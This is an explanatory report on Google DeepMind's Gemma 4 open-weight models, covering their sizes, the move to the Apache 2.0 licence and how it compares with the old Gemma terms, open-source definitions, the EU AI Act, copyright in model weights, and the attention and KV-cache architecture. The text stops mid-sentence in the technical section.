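# Gemma 4: Google DeepMind's open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence

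## What did Google DeepMind release?

Gemma 4 is a family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released on 2 April 2026. The models take in text and images, and some also take in sound. They all answer in text. Anyone may download them and run them on their own hardware, whereas the large models in Google's Gemini line run only on Google's servers. Google first released four sizes (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B) and added a fifth, 12B, on 3 June. All five come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. The Decoder noted that Google had not used this licence for earlier Gemma models.

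In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google called the models "byte for byte, the most capable open models". Its main evidence was their ranking on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's blind votes between two answers. The day before the release, the 31B model ranked third among open models and the 26B-A4B model sixth, ahead of some models that Google said were twenty times their size. Google also promised "near-zero latency" on phones for the two small models, and said that either of the large ones would fit on a single 80 GB Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). It reported 400 million downloads of Gemma models since the first generation and more than 100,000 variants made by other developers.

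Apart from the Arena ranking, these were Google's own claims, and launch-day coverage such as Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* mostly repeated them. At least one needs qualifying. Google advertised training on more than 140 languages, but Google DeepMind's model card, the data sheet that accompanies the weights, lists ready-to-use support for 35 or more.

### What a user downloads

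To run a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (60 in the 31B model) that combine it with stored numbers through multiplication and addition. The last layer's output gives the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. In the basic version of this procedure, a 300-token answer takes about 300 rounds.

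The stored numbers are the weights, or parameters, and "31B" means roughly 31 billion of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model predicts its training material well, and after that they stay fixed while the model answers. Engadget's description of parameters as settings that a model can "tweak to generate an output" is therefore misleading. Training is the expensive part. The finished weights fit on one H100, but according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google used 10,240 of its own TPU v6e chips to pre-train the 31B model.

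The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including the question, any attached documents and the answer so far. It is 128K tokens for E2B and E4B and 256K for the other three. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, 128K tokens is nearly 100,000 words, about the length of a novel.

The memory needed for a model's weights depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each one. At the default 16 bits, or two bytes, the 31B model's weights take up a little over 60 GB. Google's documentation, which adds an allowance for overhead, gives 69.9 GB at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation. It rounds the weights, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but it can allow a model to run on a good gaming card instead of a data-centre processor. None of these figures includes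 the memory for the text in the context window, which grows with the length of the text.

Google publishes the weights in two forms. The pre-trained form continues whatever text it receives. The instruction-tuned form, which most people want, has been trained further to respond to requests. Developers can continue training on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, fine-tuned an earlier Gemma to make its Bulgarian-first model, BgGPT. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, but Google warns that it takes much more memory than running the model. Developers commonly reduce the memory needed with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

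All of this depends on having the weights. Large Gemini models run on Google's machines, so users send their prompts to Google over the internet, and Google sets the price and decides when to change or retire a model. Gemma 4 users can download the files from the model-distribution sites Hugging Face, Kaggle or Ollama and then work offline. Their copy will keep working whatever Google later decides. Omar Sanseviero, a core contributor to Gemma 4, gave a talk about it a week after the release. According to AI Engineer's summary of the talk, openness in practice means control over where the model runs and how one adapts it. Google also hosts the 26B-A4B and 31B models for people who would rather use Gemma 4 as a service.

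The Gemma Team released the models' weights but describes the training data only by kind (web documents, code, images and, for three of the models, audio), with a cut-off date of January 2025. An outsider can run and alter the models but could not rebuild them from that description.

### The five models

The parameter counts below come from the model card. For the 26B-A4B and 31B models, they exclude the vision encoder, a separate network of about 550 million parameters that converts images into a form the language model can use. With the encoder included, the 31B model has about 31.25 billion parameters. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective", a count that excludes some large lookup tables.

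| Model | Released | Parameters | Context window | Accepted inputs | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 April 2026 | 2.3B effective, 5.1B in all | 128K tokens | Text, images, audio | Phones, Raspberry Pi and similar small devices |
| E4B | 2 April 2026 | 4.5B effective, 8B in all | 128K tokens | Text, images, audio | Phones and similar small devices |
| 12B | 3 June 2026 (later addition) | 11.95B, all active | 256K tokens | Text, images, audio | Laptops with 16 GB of memory |
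| 26B-A4B | 2 April 2026 | 25.2B in all, 3.8B active | 256K tokens | Text, images | Workstations; consumer graphics cards when quantised |
| 31B | 2 April 2026 | 30.7B, all active | 256K tokens | Text, images | Workstations; consumer graphics cards when quantised |

All five also accept short videos, as a series of still frames.

The two largest models are close in size but built differently. The 31B model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its main weights for every token. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 128 small sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a routing step scores the experts and selects eight, and one further expert runs for every token. The model therefore uses only 3.8 billion weights for any one token, about an eighth of the number in the 31B model. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigns the experts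 subjects. Google DeepMind states that the model runs almost as fast as one with 4 billion parameters.

The design reduces computation but saves little memory. Each token may need a different eight experts, so all the weights have to be loaded. By Google's figures, the 26B-A4B model needs 57.7 GB at 16 bits, against 69.9 GB for the 31B, and 14.4 GB against 17.5 GB at 4 bits. A graphics card that is too small for the 31B will often be too small for the 26B-A4B as well. Google recommends the 26B-A4B where speed matters most, and the 31B for the quality of its answers and as a base for fine-tuning.

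The 12B model is a dense model that falls between E4B and 26B-A4B in size. Google's developer guide says its decoder, the part that produces text, has the same structure as the 31B model's. Unlike the rest of the family, it has no separate encoders, so image patches and raw sound go almost directly into the language model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes it as small enough for a laptop with 16 GB of memory and close to the 26B-A4B model on standard benchmarks. The memory claim holds only for quantised versions. Google's documentation lists the model's memory requirement as 26.7 GB at 16 bits, 13.4 GB at 8 bits and 6.7 GB at 4 bits, so the 8-bit version would leave little room for anything else on a 16 GB laptop.

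### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

Google started the Gemma line in February 2024 with two text-only models, which had 2 and 7 billion parameters and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Gemma 2 followed in June 2024 with up to 27 billion parameters and the same context window. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, came in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. All but the smallest accepted images and had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Fortune (2025) judged that the longer window only brought Google level with rivals such as Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek. Later in 2025, Google released Gemma 3n, a branch of the family for phones and laptops. Gemma 4's E2B and E4B take their names from Gemma 3n, as well as the lookup tables that their "effective" parameter count leaves out.

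Google kept adding to Gemma 4 after launching it in April 2026. On 5 May it released drafters, small helper networks that speed up text generation. The 12B model followed on 3 June. According to LabIndex, a small website that tracks model releases, Google released 4-bit versions of all five sizes on 5 June. Ordinary quantisation rounds a model's weights after training, but Google used quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. The technical report came out in July.

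No Gemma 5 had appeared by early December 2026. On 23 November the official documentation site, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, still listed Gemma 4 as the current generation. The newer entries on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma*, were specialised models. They included DiffusionGemma, an offshoot of Gemma 4 that Google designed for fast text generation and had listed by August, and EmbeddingGemma 2, which represents text, code, images, video and audio in one numerical form. At the start of December, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs. Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that it is also a Gemma 4 model.

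Google links Gemma 4 to Gemini 3, the generation of its closed models from November 2025. Despite the matching number, Gemma 4 is older than Gemini 4, which Google's closed line had reached by November 2026.

### The link to Gemini 3

Google's launch post describes Gemma 4 as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, uses nearly the same phrase. Engadget's headline instead used "built off of Gemini 3", which makes Gemma 4 sound like a cut-down copy of the larger model, a claim Google's documents don't make.

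The phrase is also older than Gemini 3. The Gemma Team's 2024 report on the first generation was subtitled *Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology*. In 2025 Google credited Gemini, in its documentation, with the "inspiration and technological lineage" of Gemma. The most concrete of these general statements is that the models "share technical and infrastructure components with Gemini", which comes from a Google description of Gemma reproduced on SourceForge, a software directory.

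The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* identifies some of what Gemma 4 shares with Gemini. Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google trained the larger models with a method from Gemini that lets a run continue on fewer chips when some fail, which shortens an interruption from many minutes to a few seconds. The Gemma Team also states that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models. The report cites the 2025 Gemini 2.5 paper for both the tokenizer and the training method, and does not mention Gemini 3. The team says its approach to pre-training and post-training was similar to the one it used for Gemma 3.

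Gemma 4 may be more closely tied to Gemini than Google has described. Google trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. If "similar" includes distillation, Gemma 4 also had a teacher, and a Gemini model would be the obvious candidate. But this is a guess, because the report mentions neither distillation nor a teacher, and outsiders cannot test it against Gemini 3's weights, which Google has not published.

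The Next Web (2026) reported at launch that Gemma 4's E2B and E4B models are the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, which Google planned to put on Android phones later in the year. Google told Android developers that what they built on the two Gemma models would be compatible with Gemini Nano 4.

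## What did the change to the Apache 2.0 licence allow?

Companies could build commercial products on Gemma well before April 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the first generation came without the kind of commercial restriction that Meta had put on Llama 2 to keep large competitors from using it. Gemma 4 changed the conditions of use. Earlier Gemma models come with Google's own contract, which lets Google forbid particular uses, revise the list of forbidden uses and end the agreement with anyone who breaks it. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, and its copyright permission is irrevocable.

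### The Gemma Terms of Use

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to the earlier models. People accept the terms, without signing anything, by using, copying or modifying any part of one of these models, or by using one through someone else's online service.

The terms prohibit illegal uses and anything listed in Google's separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Much of that list, which dates from February 2024, covers conduct that is illegal almost everywhere, such as fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Some of it covers activity that is lawful in many countries, such as making a sexual chatbot. Other entries are vague, like the one on content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people". The entry most likely to worry a business concerns automated decisions in fields that affect people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment, healthcare and insurance. Google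 placed it under a heading about content intended to mislead, so it is unclear whether it bans all automated decisions in those fields or only deceptive ones.

Google reserves the right to update the list of prohibited uses, which the terms refer to by web address, so a company can build a product around a permitted use that Google later adds to the list. It is less clear whether an update would bind someone who had accepted the earlier version. According to one clause, the terms contain everything the two sides agreed as of the date of acceptance, so a user could argue that later additions don't count.

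Google has also changed the terms. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected in 2024 to a clause that obliged users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of Gemma. He pointed out that one of the main attractions of running a model oneself is that updates can't break carefully tested prompts. By March 2025 Google had dropped the obligation and kept only a statement that it may update Gemma. The April 2026 version has the same clauses as the March 2025 version, plus a sentence that refers Gemma 4 users to a different licence.

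Anyone who distributes a Gemma model must also pass on the restrictions. The distributor must include them as an enforceable provision in its own agreement with the recipient, provide a copy of Google's terms, and mark any files it has modified. A downloadable copy must also come with a text file containing a notice prescribed by Google. Distribution includes offering the model's functions over the internet, so a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model is still a distributor.

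Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it "reasonably believes" breaks the agreement. Google has no connection to a copy on someone else's computer, so in practice remote restriction could mean cutting off access to a hosted service or asking a download site to remove a derivative. Termination is the more serious threat. Google may end the agreement over a breach of any term, after which the user must delete every copy they hold of Gemma and of every "Model Derivative", including any product a company has spent months fine-tuning.

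### Models trained on Gemma's answers

How far these duties reach depends on the definition of "Model Derivatives", which plainly includes fine-tuned versions because they are modifications of Gemma. Ars Technica reported when Gemma 4 came out that the old terms could also extend to other AI models trained on text that Gemma produced.

The wording supports that reading, but the developer's purpose matters. A separate model becomes a derivative if its developer transfers patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or output to it "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data, meaning examples that Gemma generated for the purpose. If a developer has Gemma 3 answer a million questions and trains a small model of a completely different design to answer in the same way, the small model is a Model Derivative even though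 it contains none of Gemma's weights. The use restrictions apply to it, and its developer must impose them on everyone who receives it.

The purpose matters, though. If the developer instead has Gemma label a million emails as spam or not spam and trains a filter on the labels, the filter probably isn't meant to "perform similarly to Gemma". Google could reply that the filter performs similarly at this one task, and the terms don't specify how much similarity is enough.

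These conditions do not apply to Gemma's answers. Google claims no rights in them and states that they are not Model Derivatives. Someone who trains a model on a large collection of web pages, a few of which contain text by Gemma, does not have the purpose the definition requires and has no obvious agreement with Google. The definition therefore covers deliberate imitation, but it is unclear whether it covers narrower uses of Gemma as a source of training data. This mattered to developers because generating training data is now a common use of language models.

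### What Apache 2.0 grants and requires

The Apache Software Foundation published version 2.0 of its licence in January 2004, for ordinary software. The text in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) gives everyone a permanent, worldwide and free copyright licence to copy, adapt, display, perform and distribute the work, and to license it to others. According to *Licence Profile*, a legal commentary on Apache 2.0, these rights parallel those the US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner. In effect, everyone may do what would otherwise need the owner's permission.

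The licence also expressly grants patent rights, which the Gemma Terms of Use do not. Each contributor licenses any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the work. This is relevant to Gemma because Google holds a US patent on the Transformer, the type of network on which Gemma and most other language models are based. The scope of the grant is uncertain, because weights do nothing until other software runs them, and lawyers could dispute whether the weights "necessarily" infringe a patent on the running network.

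A company loses its patent licence for Gemma 4 only if it sues someone, alleging that the model infringes the company's own patents. The patent licence ends on the day the company files the suit, but the company keeps its copyright licence.

The obligations begin when someone distributes copies, so they don't apply to a company that only runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Distributors must include a copy of the licence, put prominent notices on files they have changed, and keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the source form of the work. If the original includes a NOTICE file, they must also include its attributions. They may put their own modifications under different terms, including a closed commercial licence, and need not publish them.

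A user pointed out that the Hugging Face page for the instruction-tuned E4B model carried the label "Apache 2.0" but the download contained no licence file, and asked Google to add one (namton1727, *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*). The label makes Google's intention clear enough, but a company that redistributes the model has to supply the licence text, and must get a copy from elsewhere if the file is missing.

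Apache 2.0 permits the use of Google's names and logos only as is customary for describing a work's origin. A company may state that it based its product on Gemma 4 but can't present the product as Google's. The licence also disclaims all warranties, including any assurance that the work doesn't infringe other people's rights, and excludes most liability for damage. The Gemma Terms of Use contain similar clauses on both points, so the change of licence gave users nothing new on either.

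### One company under both sets of terms

A hypothetical software firm fine-tunes a Gemma model to sort job applications and sells it to employers. Some download the model and others use it over the internet. Later, the firm trains a smaller, cheaper model on the large one's answers. The table compares the firm's position if it starts from the 27B model of Gemma 3, under the Gemma Terms of Use, with its position if it starts from the 31B model of Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0.

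| Question | Gemma 3 27B (Gemma Terms of Use) | Gemma 4 31B (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| May the firm charge? | Yes | Yes |
| What must its sales contract contain? | Google's use restrictions, as an enforceable provision | Nothing about permitted uses |
| What goes with each download? | Google's terms, Google's notice, and notices on changed files | The Apache licence, existing notices, and notices on changed files |
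| Do conditions apply to the online service? | Yes, except for the notice file | No |
| What about the smaller model? | Very probably a Model Derivative, with the same duties | No use restrictions |
| Does the firm get a patent licence? | Not expressly | Yes, until it sues over patents in Gemma 4 |
| Can Google end the permission? | Yes, after any breach, and the firm must then delete its models | No general right to terminate |

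The licence change matters most when a customer does something the firm didn't plan. For example, an employer might stop reading the applications that the model ranks lowest and reject them automatically. Under the old policy, this may be a prohibited automated decision about employment, depending on how one reads the heading above that rule. The firm could be in breach as well as the customer, because the policy also forbids allowing others to use Gemma in prohibited ways. A cautious firm would have to monitor its customers, or forbid automatic rejection in its contract and hope that Google found this sufficient.

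With Gemma 4, the employer's conduct doesn't affect the firm's licence. The employer must still obey discrimination and data protection law, and the firm may have legal duties as the supplier. But these obligations come from legislation and the courts, and Google no longer has contractual grounds to act against harmful uses.

The firm must still meet some conditions under Apache 2.0. If it sells downloads without the licence text or removes the notices, it acts outside the licence, and Google could in principle sue for copyright infringement. But the firm can comply in an afternoon, whereas its duties under the old terms continued for as long as the product was on sale.

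### Google's reasons

In a post on its open-source blog on launch day, Google gave autonomy, control and clarity as its reasons for the change. Autonomy meant the freedom to modify the models and build on them. Control meant being able to run them privately on local hardware. Clarity meant that developers would know their rights "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", as Google had required them to do for two years.

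Of these, clarity changed most obviously with the new licence. Users of Gemma 1, 2 and 3 could already run the models on their own machines, so control in Google's sense was not new. They could also modify the models within the limits of the use policy. But the earlier licence, which Willison (2025) described in passing as "the slightly janky Gemma license", was unfamiliar to their lawyers. A contract specific to Gemma needs its own review, and another when Google revises it. Company legal departments have dealt with Apache 2.0 for two decades, and many have a standing rule that permits it.

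Only around 23% of the AI models that their publishers label "open" used Apache 2.0, according to *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a session summary on the website of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that approves open-source licences. Nearly 60% had no licence at all, which leaves users without any stated permission.

Google did not explain why it considered the use restrictions necessary in 2024 but not in 2026. Commercial motives probably played a part, since several rivals already offered their weights under standard licences.

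### Where other terms still apply

The Apache licence covers the downloaded weights but not Google's own service for running them, so the rules for using the same 31B model depend on whose computer runs it. On Google's developer forum, a user who reached Gemma 4 through Google AI Studio, a website and programming interface for trying out Google's models, asked which uses were permitted (Dawid_M, in *GEMMA API. Important question*). A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that Google's general terms for programming interfaces apply, together with its additional terms for generative AI and a prohibited use policy. Under these terms, users can build their own tools but can't resell free access. Google may also use what people type into the free tier to improve its products.

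Google also kept the older models under the old licence, which still covers products built on them. EmbeddingGemma, released in 2025 and based on Gemma 3, came with that licence. The Bulgarian model BgGPT, also built on an earlier Gemma, is a Model Derivative under its terms. Moving such a model to Apache 2.0 would mean fine-tuning again from Gemma 4. A developer who trained the new model on the old one's answers would also need to check whether the result still counts as a Model Derivative.

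Some models with related names have separate terms. Google's medical models, including MedGemma, belong to a programme called Health AI Developer Foundations. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* resembles the Gemma list, and Google can update it in the same way.

Licence terms can be confusing even for a derivative of Gemma 4, such as DiffusionGemma, which Google built from the 26B-A4B and released in June 2026. Google states that the weights are under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA also offers the model, and its page, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026), gives five sets of terms in one paragraph. NVIDIA's trial terms govern its online service, and its open model agreement governs "use of the model". The page lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy as "additional information". NVIDIA repeats this combination on the model's trial page.

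These documents can't all apply in full, because the Gemma Terms of Use forbid things that Apache 2.0 permits. Nvidia most likely copied the references from its pages for earlier Gemma models. Nvidia says it neither owns nor developed DiffusionGemma, so Google's statement about the licence should carry more weight. A business that wants to avoid the uncertainty can download the weights from Google's release and keep a record of the licence shown there.

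### Is Gemma 4 open source?

In 2024 Google was careful not to call Gemma "open source". Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) presented it as a family of "open models". Virtualization Review's *Google Puts Advanced Gemini AI Tech into 'Open Model' Gemma* (2024) explained that anyone can get an open model's weights for free, but the terms for use, redistribution and ownership of variants differ from model to model. The analyst firm RedMonk quoted Google's explanation that "existing open-source concepts can't always be directly applied to AI systems". A simpler reason was that the Gemma Terms of Use excluded particular fields of use, which the OSI's definition of open-source software, dating from the 1990s, doesn't allow.

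Apache 2.0 removes this obstacle, and some launch coverage described Gemma as newly open source. Google made a narrower claim, writing that the licence is OSI-approved and that Gemma 4 brings "essential elements" of open-source software to developers. In the model card, Google DeepMind uses the term "open-weights models".

The OSI has had a separate definition for AI, the Open Source AI Definition, since October 2024. It is based on the freedoms to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. People need the right materials to fully exercise the freedoms to study and modify, so the definition also specifies what a developer has to make available. The table below compares these requirements with what Google released.

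| Component | What Google released for Gemma 4 | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All five models, pre-trained and instruction-tuned, with quantised versions and drafters | The weights, on open terms |
| Code for running the model | Available in public libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers | Complete code, under an open-source licence |
| Code for training the model | Withheld | Complete code, under an open-source licence |
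| Code for filtering and preparing data | Withheld | Complete code, under an open-source licence |
| Training data | Withheld | A list of all public data and of data obtainable from third parties, with where to get it |
| Description of the data | The broad kinds of data and a cut-off date | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and processing, in detail |

Gemma 4 fails on the last four rows. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is fairly detailed about the structure of the networks and the chips that trained them, but much less so about the training data and methods. It gives neither the number of training tokens nor the proportions of code, web text and other material. The Gemma Team says it filtered out benchmark questions, unsafe text and material that the model might recite, but doesn't explain how. For post-training, it mentions removing examples with personal information and adding examples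 that encourage the model to hedge or refuse when it might otherwise invent an answer. An outside laboratory would have to work out the details of each step itself.

While drafting the definition, the OSI examined several existing models and found that Mixtral, which the French company Mistral had released under Apache 2.0, did not meet the requirements. It found that T5, a 2019 language model from Google, met them. Google had published T5's training code and a way to reconstruct its training data.

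Defenders of the looser usage argue that the licence is what counts, because it lets anyone use, change, share and sell Gemma 4 without asking, and people value open-source software for those rights. They add that Apache 2.0 defines the "source" form of a work as the preferred form for making changes to it. For a developer who wants a model that answers in Bulgarian or knows a company's products, that form is the weights. Very few people could use the training data and code anyway, because few have the chips to train a model of this size. Hugging Face took this view, according to veda.ng, calling the family "truly open with Apache 2 licenses".

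The same article also makes the opposite case, that users can fork the model but can't audit the data it was trained on. Without that data, outsiders can't check whether benchmark questions got past the filter, whose copyrighted works Google used, or where a particular bias comes from. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour but doesn't reveal any of this.

point.free's *Open weights are not open source* goes further. Its author, who had been making quantised versions of Gemma 4 and its drafters, argues that people who can't rebuild a model can't really create an independent version of it. Calling such a model open is, for this author, like calling a compiled program open because one can run it. The essay describes what happened with the drafters. The standard version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, refused to convert them. The author had to find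 an unfinished branch of a different version, where the tool for calibrating the quantisation crashed. The resulting files were noticeably worse than they should have been, and Google's documentation mentioned none of it.

The comparison with a compiled program is only partly right, because compiled programs are difficult to change in any useful way, whereas developers routinely adapt Gemma models from the weights alone. Much of the essay's evidence also concerns poor packaging, which Google could have fixed by publishing its quantisation recipe and supporting one program properly, without releasing any training data. But the essay's central point about rebuilding is correct, and the OSI's definition depends on it.

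Gemma 4 is therefore accurately described as "open-weight models under an open-source licence". The models do not meet the OSI's standard for open-source AI, so the term "open source" applies only to their licence.

### The EU AI Act

European law sets an easier test, which Gemma 4 appears to pass. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply documentation to businesses that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

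Article 53 of the AI Act waives the two documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The training data can stay secret. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act but fail the OSI's definition, as Gemma 4 seems to do.

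The Gemma Terms of Use would have made the exemption harder to claim. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that impose conditions once a product has a certain number of users. It left some room for proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. Google's old list of prohibited uses included some restrictions of that kind, but it also included broad ones, and Google could change it. Apache 2.0 avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict how the model is used.

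Google gains only modestly. It already publishes a model card and a technical report, although the documentation for authorities would have to be more detailed. Open-source models still require a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The legislators reasoned in the Act's preamble that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or compliance with copyright law. Critics of the term "open source" complain about the same lack of information.

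The exemption also disappears for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the 31B model, this gives

6 × 30.7 billion × number of tokens = 10²⁵,

which works out at about 54 trillion tokens. Google hasn't disclosed the number for Gemma 4. It trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion, and the same amount here would come to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Post-training adds to the total, but the 31B model is probably below the line.

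The effect is limited for the firm with the job-application software. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. But the Act separately classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, even if the underlying model has an open-source licence. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the firm will have to meet them whichever Gemma model it used.

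### Does copyright protect the weights at all?

Many lawyers doubt that Google has any rights in the weights to license, as both licences assume. US copyright protects original expression by a human author. Google's engineers chose the data, the structure of the network and the training settings, but an algorithm calculated the billions of values in the file. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that model weights are largely not copyrightable and that the restrictions developers attach to them may be hard to enforce. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

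Copyright doesn't protect purely functional decisions, and most of the engineers' choices aim at making the model work better. That weakens the counterargument that their choices are creative in the way a photographer's are, even though the camera records the image. In the EU, a developer might instead rely on the special right that protects investment in databases. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that this right covers investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new data, and weights look more like created data.

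If the doubters are right and copyright doesn't protect the weights, the Gemma Terms of Use would survive only as a contract, which binds the people who agreed to it. Google could try to enforce it against a company that had accepted the terms, but would have more difficulty with a stranger who got the file from a third party. The duty to write the restrictions into every onward agreement makes more sense then, because it creates a chain of contracts that doesn't depend on copyright. The question hardly matters to users under Apache 2.0, since they have permission if copyright protects the weights and need none if it doesn't. Without copyright, Google would lose its ability to insist on the notices, but the patent licence would be unaffected.

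Other people's copyright is a more practical concern. Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. Apache 2.0 doesn't protect Gemma 4 users from such claims, since Google can license only its own rights and gives no warranty about anyone else's.

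## How do the 26B and 31B models handle long texts on one machine?

A long text takes up memory in addition to the weights, because the software keeps intermediate results for every token it has processed. If every layer of the 31B model kept them for the whole text, a full window of 262,144 tokens would need about 258 GB, roughly four times the size of the 16-bit weights. Gemma 4's design reduces this to 14 to 22 GB, depending on the software.

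### Attention and the KV cache

Most of a layer's calculation treats each token separately. Attention is the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. In "Anna put the letter in the drawer and locked it", the model needs to add information from "drawer" to the numbers that represent "it".

For each token, the layer multiplies the token's list of numbers by three sets of weights, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. The layer then turns the totals into shares that add up to one:

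share of token j = exp(query · key of j) ÷ sum of exp(query · key) over all tokens so far

The output is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. If "drawer" gets a share of 0.7, its value makes up 70% of what attention adds to "it". Each layer runs many copies of this process in parallel, called "heads", each with its own weights. The 31B model has 32 query heads per layer.

Each new token's query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Those never change, since a token draws only on the text before it. The software therefore calculates them once and stores them in the KV cache. For each token, one layer adds

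2 × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Most layers in the 31B model have 16 key-value heads, each of which stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each for every token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, a token adds 16,384 bytes per layer. Sixty such layers would add almost a megabyte per token, although a token is only a few letters long. Doubling the number of tokens would double the memory the cache needs.

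### Five local layers for each global one

In both models, the largest memory saving comes from limiting most layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the software can delete older keys and values from their cache. These sliding-window (or local) layers come in groups of five, with a global layer after each group that draws on the whole text. The 31B model has 50 local and 10 global layers, the 26B-A4B has 25 and 5, and the last layer in each is global.

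Information can still travel further than 1,024 tokens through local layers, because each layer works on the output of the one below, which already includes information from earlier text. In a visual guide, Maarten Grootendorst, a core contributor to Gemma 4, compares this to a game of telephone, in which the message gets weaker each time it is passed on. The global layers give the model direct access to distant text.

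Google's *Gemma explained* describes the same five-to-one pattern and 1,024-token window in Gemma 3, so this saving isn't new. Once the local layers have filled their windows, all further growth comes from the global layers, which is where most of Gemma 4's changes are.

The first change reduces the number of key-value heads. In the 31B model, two query heads share each key-value head in a local layer and eight share each one in a global layer, so a global layer has 4 key-value heads instead of 16. Google doubled the size of each head from 256 to 512 numbers to compensate, so the cache for a global layer shrinks by half instead of three quarters.

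### Shared keys and values

The second change is that the global layers of the 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B models use the key as the value too, so they have no separate weights for values. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a 37.5% reduction in the cache. The reduction is less than half because of how the model keeps track of word order.

Comparing a query with a key doesn't by itself take into account where the two tokens are in the text, so most language models add position information with rotary positional encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because queries and keys both rotate, the match between them depends on the distance between the tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian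 (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of that.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined how the first-generation Gemma 7B used these pairs. A few heads used the fast pairs to pick out tokens at a particular distance, such as the previous one. But the model used the slow pairs much more, and the researchers suspect these carry meaning. Slow rotation hardly disturbs that meaning within a paragraph, but over 100,000 tokens even the slowest pair turns by about ten radians, more than one and a half full circles. The researchers proved that information carried this way can't remain reliable over long contexts. They proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs, and found that it improved results in test models with 2 billion parameters.

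Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE with p = 0.25 in its global layers, so 128 of the 512 numbers in each key rotate. The local layers keep ordinary RoPE, since they never attend across distances above 1,024 tokens.

A value must not rotate, because it carries content and not position. The code in Hugging Face's Transformers library therefore makes two versions of each key. *v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers*, a technical note that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a developer who was fine-tuning Gemma 4, quotes the relevant lines. The code normalises both versions, meaning that it adjusts them to a standard size, but only the version that serves as the key also gets rotated. In the 384 unrotated positions, the two versions differ only by fixed factors learned in training. Software can apply those factors to the query instead, so it needs to store these numbers only once. The 128 rotated numbers need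 separate storage. Each head therefore stores
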